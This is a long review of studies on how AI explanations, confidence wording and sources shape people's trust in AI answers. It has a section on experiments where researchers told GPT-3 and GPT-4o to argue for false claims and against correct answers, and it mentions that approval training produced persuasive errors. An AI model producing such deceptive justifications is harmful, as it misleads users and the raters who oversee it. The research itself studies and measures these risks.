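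A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in bare answers, which is a change in response bias. The extra text did not improve their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that the two do not differ.

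Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. But the longer texts also contained more reasons, and people may have read these closely without being able to tell good ones from bad. The data fit this account equally well. Most people had little specialist knowledge, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the model's answers no more accurately than others did. Under either account, raters who cannot check the content accept more wrong answers when the explanations are longer.

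### Wording that follows the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and people's confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They set two confidence thresholds for each model and treated "not sure" as the matching wording below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one. They kept only the ratings from people who had happened to see the matching wording.

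| | ECE, model | ECE, people, default text | ECE, people, matched text | AUC, model | AUC, people, default text | AUC, people, matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, so no participant used a system whose wording was consistently matched, and using one might change how people respond. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which somewhat inflates the matched figures. With GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the thresholds they tried was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for default explanations. Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the reasons it gives, so in a further experiment with 81 people,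 the models reworded their default explanations to sound more or less certain. The improvement was similar.

Wording matched to the model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. An AUC of 0.75 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the model is more confident in the wrong one about a quarter of the time. In those pairs, matched wording would tend to make people trust the wrong answer more.

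Better judgments of reliability also did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing which other option to choose. This is less of a problem for a rater who only has to accept or reject an output.

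### Reasoning shown to people who know something the AI does not

In the studies above, most people knew less than they needed to judge the answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the opposite situation in a pre-registered experiment with 752 people. Participants played hiring managers and learned from ten past decisions which candidates a company hires. They then made 40 decisions, first without help and again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

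For the first 20 candidates, participants had the same ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the last 20, they also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. This rating had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers set the weights so that people would be less accurate than the AI when they lacked the personality rating and more accurate when they had it.

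One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs, each giving a different reason.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating for the person | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

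Participants relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but when they saw its reasoning, they reduced their reliance less and gained less accuracy from their extra knowledge. Making their own decision first did not prevent this. The researchers measured trust as agreement with the AI's recommendation and did not separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. Agreement does hurt accuracy in the second half, because people could by then do better than the AI. The smaller accuracy gain is harder to interpret, because seeing the reasoning had slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was a good policy. Part of the smaller gain therefore reflects a better starting point.

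The three-paragraph version produced no more agreement than the one-paragraph version, which seems to conflict with the effect of length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Two differences in design may explain this. Each participant in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment saw long, short and bare versions, so a long one could stand out, while each person in the hiring experiment saw only one length. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also rated confidence as a percentage, which can register changes too small to turn a "no" into a "yes".

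The reasoning in the hiring experiment was also more one-sided than what a model produces while it works. For the extensive version, Chen and colleagues asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the AI were still making up its mind. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning with a clear decision. These instructions would have removed most of the hesitation and reversals that might have made readers suspicious. The result applies to polished summaries and may not apply to full reasoning traces.

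### Links and documents beside the answer

Sources had a different effect from explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When the reply contained no explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links gave people independent evidence, whereas an explanation came from the same system as the answer. The linked pages were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one for a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the mistake.

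Participants opened at least one source link in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Careful people may click more, so this difference does not measure the effect of reading a source. Some participants also wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. If the links were broken, irrelevant or led to invented references, trusting answers because they have links would lead people to accept more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues caution that their result depends on good sources.

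Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68% to 77%. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With half of Theta's answers wrong, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw sources alone and 51.5% when they also saw an explanation. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted to each kind of reply in the same way, they would have answered 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with an explanation added. The two formats would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 57% of the time. Above that level, adding an explanation leads to more correct decisions even though it increases over-trust, because people who doubt the AI reject many good answers.

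Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites with the help of an AI system, which judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents with relevant evidence by clicking on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict that referred to the documents, and another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. A third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The researchers chose this question because, in early trials that asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI.

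| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

These raters could tell correct predictions from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence. But the study was large enough to reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects. Use of wrong predictions was 4 points higher with explanations of the verdict, close to the rise of almost 5 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies' results on wrong answers differ less than their conclusions suggest.

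People used the evidence far more than in the earlier experiment. All but three participants opened at least some of it, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Easy access probably helped, as did explanations that pointed to particular passages. But explanations also replaced some checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but weaker tendency, as people clicked links slightly less often when the reply included an explanation.

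It is not certain that the evidence caused the high d′, because there was no comparison group without access to it. Unlike Theta's questions, the claims were not selected for being counterintuitive, and participants who were unsure could choose more research instead of committing to an answer.

Participants used 63% of the predictions shown with a high certainty percentage and 47% of those shown with a low one. The researchers had balanced certainty against correctness, so in this set of claims a high percentage, unlike the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, did not indicate that the verdict was right. People follow statements of certainty whether or not they are informative.

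### Explanations that point out a weak answer

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that explanations moved people towards better answers. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer based on them. Participants saw two responses to the same query and said which they trusted more. One response drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well, while the other covered only one aspect of it or relied only on what the language model had learned in training. Participants then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. They preferred the more reliable response in 84 of 300 judgments before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

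These explanations described how well each response was supported rather than arguing for it, and the researchers made sure that the descriptions were true. The good response might come with a list of supporting passages, and the weak one with what amounted to a warning that it had no traceable origin or missed important points. Even so, participants did not choose the better response in 135 of the 300 judgments. Some found the other response clearer or more practical, and some thought that sources did not matter for questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

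The size of the shift is also uncertain. Participants always judged each pair without explanations first, and being asked again right after seeing new information may have encouraged them to change their minds. No control group judged the pairs twice without explanations. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. The weaker responses were less well supported but not necessarily wrong, so the study measures a preference for better-sourced text, not a false-positive rate.

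This result most likely differs from those of Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues because of what the explanations contained. ChatGPT justified whichever answer the researchers gave it, and people rated its justifications for right and wrong answers equally highly. The hiring system likewise gave only reasons that supported its recommendation. Explanations like these make people more likely to accept an answer but do little to help them judge whether it is right. The descriptions of support in the search study, the accurate links beside Theta's answers and the matched statements of confidence all varied with the quality of the answer, so people who paid attention to them could judge it better.

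The form of the decision may also have contributed. Someone comparing two responses can prefer the better-supported one without believing either, but participants in the hiring task had to decide on each candidate while seeing only one recommendation. The researchers in the search study also already knew which response was weak and could label it, while a working system would have to detect the weakness itself. It may be able to check whether a retrieved passage supports a statement, but the statement can still be false if the source is wrong.

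## Explanations that argue for false claims

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT justify whichever answer they gave it. Other researchers have used the same method to measure how much an argument for a false claim, or against a true one, changes people's judgments. Researchers can use this method to produce wrong explanations whenever they need them, but people may react differently to these arguments than to a model's ordinary mistakes.

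### A wrong label with and without a reason

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had people judge news headlines with help from an AI system that was wrong about half the time. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true statement is false or a false one is true.

GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it 12 examples from a fact-checking dataset, gave it a headline and had it complete a sentence beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". Only one opening was correct for each headline, so GPT-3 could write both an honest and a deceptive explanation. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation reported the organisation's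 denial, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline. The researchers ranked them automatically, favouring those closest in meaning to the headline and least repetitive, then checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones by hand. They ended up with 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

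Each participant rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, the system labeled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. For headlines, 289 people saw only the label and 300 also saw an explanation. Because an explanation always comes with a label, the researchers needed the first group to tell whether people were following the argument or just the label.

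In the second half of the preregistered experiment, other participants judged trivia statements. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports both halves, with 23,840 ratings from 1,192 participants. The 2025 version focuses on the 589 people who judged headlines and their 11,780 ratings. The table gives the average final ratings implied by the researchers' regression.

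| | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

For headlines, the label had a larger effect than the explanation. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a right one, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.25. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.01 points and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.25. The paper's text gives larger figures of −1.72 for the label and −0.72 for the explanation on true headlines, and 0.32 for the explanation on false ones. These larger figures are interaction terms, which measure how much one effect differs from another. They are statistically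 significant, but they must be added to other coefficients to get the change in belief.

A quarter of a point is a small change on a five-point scale, but it reversed the order of true and false headlines. People still rated true headlines slightly higher when they saw only a wrong label, but rated false headlines higher when they also saw an explanation. Explanations for right labels widened the gap in favor of true headlines from 1.94 to 2.16 points. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, explanations would help them separate true from false headlines overall once the system was right about 70% of the time.

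False headlines shown with a deceptive explanation still had an average rating below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards "false" on average. The averages do not show how many participants rated these headlines above the midpoint, so they cannot be used to work out a false-positive rate.

For trivia, wrong labels shifted ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points, and explanations did not significantly change this effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and need less persuading. Participants may also have known so little about the statements that they followed the label even without an explanation. They did report knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, but no less about the true trivia than about the true headlines.

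The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. The researchers measured belief change as the absolute difference between a participant's ratings of a headline before and after the AI's feedback. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of false headlines by 0.68 points on average, and honest ones by 0.39. For true headlines, the figures were 0.94 and 0.54. The researchers did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like false news, may be more novel or stir more emotion.

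A simpler reason is that participants' first ratings already leaned towards the correct answer. Assuming participants mostly moved their ratings towards the AI's verdict, those first ratings averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and between 3.2 and 3.3 for true ones. An honest explanation could therefore lower the rating of a typical false headline by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. By the same estimate, wrong labels without explanations also changed ratings more than correct labels did. The result is thus weak evidence that GPT-3 wrote better arguments for falsehoods than for truths.

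### Logical flaws and personal traits

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, the verdict follows if the explanation is true. One invalid explanation used a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election to support a false story about Michelle Obama filing for divorce. The researchers report that invalid deceptive explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones (p = 0.02) and made no significant difference for true headlines. The 0.35 is again an interaction term, and the coefficients imply a difference of about 0.23 points. The researchers conclude that training in logic could help people resist deceptive explanations.

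The evidence for this is weak because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones accompanied different headlines. According to the preprint's list of materials, seven of the 11 false headlines had an invalid explanation, including the claims that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it, which is easier to believe, had a valid explanation. Readers may have doubted the headlines rather than noticed the faulty logic. To tell which happened, researchers would have to write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline.

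Analytic thinking did not clearly protect people from being misled. The researchers measured it with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Earlier studies had linked high scores to skill at spotting false news, but in this study scores did not significantly change the effect of wrong labels or deceptive explanations. Three questions measure the trait only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

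Wrong labels had a stronger effect on people who reported more trust in AI. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with ratings about 0.3 points higher for false headlines with a wrong label, and explanations did not significantly change this. But participants answered the trust questions at the end, so agreeing with the system may have increased their trust rather than resulted from it.

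In Danry and colleagues' study, self-rated knowledge gave people slight protection against a wrong label, and a deceptive explanation removed most of it. One standard deviation more of self-rated knowledge lowered belief in false headlines by 0.16 points with a wrong label alone, but by only 0.05 points with a deceptive explanation. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' suggestion that people who consider themselves knowledgeable might be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Participants rated their knowledge of each headline after judging it, so a detailed explanation may also have made them feel better informed.

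### Arguments about commonsense answers

Few participants could have known from memory whether a headline about a bill in the Florida legislature was true. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions that most people can answer without help. The researchers took 50 questions about social situations from the Social IQA benchmark and 50 about general common sense from CommonsenseQA. One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct option is the bedroom. For each question, the researchers used the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option, or distractor.

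Raters saw one option at a time and judged its plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had written two rationales for each option, one arguing for it and one against, each up to two sentences long. The researchers had told it to argue the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary. Raters saw the rationale for the option, the one against it, or both. Five people rated each option in each condition, which gave 3,000 new ratings. For the condition without a rationale, the researchers reused 1,000 ratings from their 2024 study.

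| | Average with no rationale | Change with rationale for | Change with rationale against | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct options, social | 4.11 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Correct options, general | 4.35 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Distractors, social | 2.34 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Distractors, general | 2.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Rationales against a correct option lowered the option's rating by more than a point on both sets of questions, and some of these arguments were poor. One question describes Riley getting under a blanket to keep warm and asks what Riley needs to do first. The correct option is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's rationale against it was that Riley already has the blanket, which ignores that the question is about an earlier moment. The option's average rating fell by 3.2 points.

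Correct options also received lower ratings with a rationale supporting them than with no rationale. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious implies that it is in doubt, or that calling it "plausible" undersells it. But the ratings without a rationale came from a different study, and the new raters may have been stricter. Comparing only the new ratings avoids this problem, and it shows that whether a rationale argued for or against an option had a substantial effect. Correct options scored 1.12 points higher with a rationale for them than with one against them on the social questions, and 0.63 points higher on the general ones. For distractors, the differences were 0.96 and 0.90.

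The researchers also report that initial ratings had a strong anchoring effect, meaning that people stayed close to their first assessment. But different people gave the ratings with and without rationales, and the regression does not show anchoring. An option that scored one point higher than another without a rationale scored only about half a point higher with one, whereas firmly anchored ratings would have kept the whole difference. Chance variation in averages of five ratings could also make the difference shrink like this.

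### What the shifts mean for annotation

Companies and researchers often ask annotators to judge items like these when they build or check datasets. Without rationales, raters scored correct options 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than distractors. The gap shrank to about 1.0 when they saw a rationale supporting each option. When they saw a rationale against each option, it shrank to 0.9 on the social questions and 1.3 on the general ones. Ratings collected with a model's rationales are therefore not interchangeable with ratings collected without them, even on questions that people can judge unaided.

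An explanation for a wrong answer may argue both for that answer and against the correct one. On the social questions, wrong options with a rationale for them averaged 2.81, while correct options with a rationale against them averaged 2.72. Nobody in the experiment saw the two side by side, but these averages suggest that an explanation that does both could cancel the correct option's advantage.

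The instructions told raters to take the explanation "into consideration", which may have made the effect larger. Some raters may have adjusted their ratings to comply without changing their minds. That matters for a study of beliefs, but an annotated dataset contains the rating either way. A lower rating for a correct option is also not always a mistake, because plausibility is a matter of degree and a rationale can point to circumstances the rater had not considered, such as a shared bedroom. The shrinking gap is a clearer sign of a problem, because the correct option should remain the most plausible one.

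Using a model as the rater would not avoid this problem. The researchers gave the same items to 17 language models, and rationales against correct options lowered the average ratings of OpenAI's models by about 1.7 points, more than they lowered people's ratings. Showing human raters both rationales did not restore the gap either, leaving it at 1.0 on the social questions and 1.5 on the general ones. A later section covers Palod and colleagues' test of two-sided explanations on exam problems.

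In both experiments, wrong arguments against correct claims changed ratings more than wrong arguments for incorrect ones. Deceptive explanations, together with their labels, changed ratings of true headlines by 0.94 points and of false headlines by 0.68. In Palta and colleagues' study, ratings shifted by more than a point for correct options and less than half a point for incorrect options. Research on over-trust usually counts the wrong answers that people accept. But an AI system that reviews work by people or other models can also persuade raters to reject correct answers, and the false-positive rate does not include these errors.

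### From instructed arguments to ordinary errors

Readers see only the text of an explanation, not the instructions behind it, so they have the same evidence to judge if a model justifies an honest mistake with the same words that GPT-3 produced on instruction. Danry and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 in a way that resembles ordinary post-hoc explanation, and they did not have to ask it to lie. One part of their result carries over to ordinary errors: an argument for a wrong verdict can mislead people more than the verdict alone. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since persuasive errors arose from training on approval, without any instruction to deceive.

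The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to ordinary errors, which often contain clues that instructed arguments lack. An explanation of an uncertain answer may be hedged, contradictory or vague, which can warn a careful reader. A model told to defend a given answer may write equally confident text whether the answer is right or wrong. This may be why people rated justifications for right and wrong answers alike in Kim and colleagues' experiment but did slightly better than chance in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where models explained their own answers.

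*Confirmation bias* (2025) also studied a model's own guesses. Participants rated how likely the guess was to be right before and after a conversation with the model. Their ratings rose when the guess was wrong, but less than when it was right. In their headline experiment, Danry and colleagues found larger shifts in belief for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The two results are compatible if participants in the headline experiment had less room to move towards the truth, but they also suggest that a model's own errors are somewhat easier to resist than errors it was instructed to argue for.

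Both teams also selected unusually good arguments. Danry and colleagues chose from five candidates per headline and checked their choices by hand, while Palta and colleagues picked GPT-4o because annotators in a pilot study found its rationales the most convincing. Unselected explanations from the same models would probably have had weaker effects. But both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may write better arguments without any selection.

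The effect could be larger or smaller with different claims. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 defend some claims that many readers would dismiss immediately, such as the story about Cheney's execution. A model's ordinary errors are more likely to involve difficult questions, where a wrong answer may also seem reasonable to a person. Raters would then know less that could help them resist the explanation. But the trivia result suggests that people who know little may follow the verdict with or without an explanation.

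Participants in the headline experiment also saw a wrong verdict about half the time. Some of these were obvious enough to make them suspicious of the system, which would have reduced the effect of the others. Someone who uses a system that is right 95% of the time has much less reason to be suspicious, and may accept an error more readily than these participants did. Neither experiment varied how often the AI was wrong, so they cannot show how much this matters.

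## Confident tone and agreement with the verdict

Danry and colleagues only asked participants how true a headline was. Park and colleagues also asked people whether the reasoning behind a verdict contained an error. They varied the reasoning, its tone and the verdict separately to test whether confident wording hides errors and whether people are less critical of reasoning that leads to a verdict they accept. They released the paper in November 2025 and later added tests of newer models.

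### Three flaws and three tones

The 800 participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judged a model's reasoning and moral verdict about one image and a short accompanying text. These came from MORALISE, a benchmark that labels conduct as wrong or not wrong by annotator consensus. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it was complete, consistent and limited to what the image or text supported. Some participants saw reasoning that passed these checks, while others saw reasoning with one planted flaw. The verdict either matched the benchmark's label or contradicted it.

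To see how the flaws differ, suppose the image shows a woman on a train with her bag on the seat beside her and an old man standing in the aisle. A clean chain of reasoning might be that the man has nowhere to sit, the bag occupies the last free seat, and people should give up seats they don't need, so the woman is acting wrongly.

- An omission removes a step on which the verdict depends. The chain might no longer mention that the bag is on the last free seat. The researchers smoothed the neighbouring sentences so that the gap did not show.
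- A contradiction rewrites a step so that it conflicts with an earlier one. Having said that the man has nowhere to sit, the chain might go on to mention several empty seats.
- A hallucination adds a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supports, such as a crutch under the man's arm.

The researchers also gave each chain one of three tones by changing a few words. In the example, writing that the woman "is" inconsiderate would be neutral, "might be" would be hedged and "definitely is" would be confident. The versions differed in length by about 1.5 tokens on average, so length cannot explain a difference between tones, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' comparison of long and short explanations.

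The question about errors came first, followed by the ratings of agreement and trust, each from 1 to 7.

### Missing steps are hard to notice

About 200 people saw each kind of chain. In this table, d′ measures how well they told flawed chains from clean ones. Reporting an error counted as a hit if the chain was flawed and as a false positive if it was clean.

| Chain | Participants who reported an error | d′ |
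|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Six in ten people missed the omissions, about twice the share who missed the contradictions. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the image. To find an omission, they have to work out what the argument should include and notice that it is missing.

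Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. That would be sensible, because everyday arguments leave out obvious steps, and anyone looking at the train picture can see where the bag is. The 39.4% therefore doesn't separate readers who overlooked a real gap from those who filled it in correctly. A gap is more dangerous when the missing step is false or doubtful, because readers may supply it without checking.

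People who missed a flaw responded almost as if the chain had been clean. Their average agreement was 4.08 and their average trust 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for clean chains. Those who reported the flaw averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues also counted how often someone missed a flaw and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of hallucinations. An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, which cannot average to 27.5%. The rate is much higher for omissions than for the other flaws in either case, but its size is uncertain.

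Language models have similar difficulty with omissions. When the researchers asked six models the same general question about errors, the models found 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, giving a model definitions of the three flaws raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, while false alarms on clean chains stayed at 20%. Telling the model to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the clean chains. Definitions might help human raters too, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

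The researchers argue that omissions are also the most common flaw in models' ordinary reasoning, which would make them a major hidden cause of over-trust. The evidence for this is weaker. They report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains they examined, but a follow-up with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, found errors of any kind in only 23%. The same judging instructions had produced false alarms in 20% of clean chains, a similar rate, so many of the apparent errors may not be real. However, two human annotators agreed with the automatic labels for 92% of a sample.

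### What the verdict does to scrutiny

Park and colleagues think that trust mostly follows agreement with the verdict. Their main evidence is the strong correlation between the two. A correlation cannot establish this, but the researchers also assigned correct and incorrect verdicts at random, so comparing the two groups shows how the verdict itself affects trust.

| Chain | Reported an error, correct / incorrect verdict | Agreement, correct / incorrect | Trust, correct / incorrect |
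|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% / 27% | 5.86 / 2.54 | 4.45 / 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% / 48% | 5.15 / 2.81 | 3.72 / 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% / 82% | 4.62 / 2.45 | 3.10 / 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% / 78% | 4.68 / 2.07 | 3.02 / 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. People trusted a contradictory chain of reasoning with a correct verdict (3.10) more than a clean chain with an incorrect one (1.97). When the verdict was correct, a contradiction still lowered trust by 1.35 points and agreement by 1.24.

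People reported more errors in every kind of chain when the verdict was incorrect, by 23 percentage points for clean chains and 17 to 27 points for flawed ones. The incorrect verdict seems to have biased them towards answering "there is an error", with little sign that they became better at finding errors. If they had read more carefully because they disliked the verdict, they should have found more of the flaws without raising so many false alarms. However, d′ was lower for incorrect verdicts than for correct ones, at 0.56 versus 1.25 for omissions and 1.53 versus 1.88 for contradictions. The average gap in raw error reports between flawed and clean chains was about 42 points for both kinds of verdict.

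The lower d′ is uncertain. Each group had only about 100 people, so the 4% false-alarm rate for correct verdicts represents about four people. Some of the reports about clean chains with incorrect verdicts may also have identified real flaws. A false conclusion cannot follow from true premises by valid steps, so a reader who rejects the verdict has reason to suspect the argument. The researchers checked these chains for the three planted flaws and for general coherence, but an argument can pass those checks and still rest on a moral assumption that the reader rejects.

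Moral questions also make "correct" hard to define, because the benchmark's labels only record what most annotators thought. Participants in this sample largely shared the annotators' views, with average agreement of 5.86 for correct verdicts on clean chains and 2.54 for incorrect ones. The labels are therefore good enough for comparing groups, but an individual who accepts an "incorrect" verdict may hold a minority opinion rather than be making a mistake.

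Based on the same averages, participants mostly rejected the incorrect verdicts, even when clean reasoning supported them. Unlike the raters of hard exam problems, they could rely on their own opinions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overlook faulty reasoning when the answer seems right than that explanations lead them to accept wrong answers. When the verdict was correct, participants missed 45% of contradictions and 69% of omissions. An annotator who checks reasoning for training data could make the same mistakes and approve a model's bad reasoning when it reaches the correct answer.

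The random assignment shows that incorrect verdicts lead to more reports of errors. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, however, the results don't prove that agreeing with a verdict makes a person less attentive. Within each group, someone who spots a flaw may reject the verdict because of it, and a generally sceptical person may both report errors and withhold agreement.

The order of the questions could have strengthened the link, because people who had just reported an error may have felt they should give lower ratings for agreement and trust. The first question also prompted everyone to look for errors. Ordinary users have no particular reason to do this, so they may detect fewer in everyday use.

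### Confident wording and missed errors

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement, 1–7 | Trust, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The share of people who reported an error was 6.5 percentage points lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. Agreement with the verdict was about the same for both tones, and self-reported trust averaged 2.70 for both. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that confident wording did no harm.

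Average trust could have looked flat even if every missed error increased a participant's trust. People who missed a flaw rated their trust about 1.1 points higher than those who reported one. If 6.5% of participants went from reporting a flaw to missing it, and their trust rose by that much, average trust would increase by only 0.07 points. The margin of error on each average was about 0.18 points, so the study was far too small to detect such a change. Averaging trust ratings over the whole sample dilutes an effect on a few people, which a question about errors measures directly. The result is therefore not good evidence that confident wording affects scrutiny but not trust.

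It is also unclear whether confident wording made people worse at spotting errors or just less willing to report them. The percentages for the three tones seem to include the clean chains, because they average about 46%, close to the 48% for all four kinds of chain. Flawed chains alone would average about 58%. Some of the reports that disappeared under confident wording could therefore have been false alarms. An appendix says that confident wording lowered detection for all three flaws, by up to 10 points for omissions. But if it lowered false alarms by a similar amount, it would mostly have made people less willing to report errors.

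The statistical support is modest. The fall in error reports is significant at the 5% level in the researchers' regression, which controls for the type of flaw and the difficulty of each situation, but a simple comparison of 47.0% with 40.5% would not be significant. Contradictions in the reasoning had a much larger effect, increasing error reports by more than 50 percentage points compared with clean chains. The abstract's claim that "delivery styles can override correctness" is too strong for these numbers.

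Other studies have found that wording has a clearer effect on reliance. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence closely followed the wording, but few of them knew enough to judge the exam answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language it tested. In the moral study, by contrast, participants could consult their own opinion of the verdict, and each saw only one tone, so they couldn't compare a confident version with a hedged one. Either difference could explain why their agreement barely changed. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that emotional or flattering wording mostly persuaded people less than neutral wording did.

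### Hedges on the right answers

Readers reported errors 3.4 points more often with hedged wording than with neutral wording, a difference well within the margin of error. But Park and colleagues had assigned the tones without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so a word like "might" could not help readers tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

Models' own hedges are only slightly more informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models express uncertainty, models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Most errors therefore sounded as sure as most correct answers, and using the wording to separate right from wrong gave an AUC of only 0.56. A reader who accepted every unhedged answer would have been wrong 40.2% of the time.

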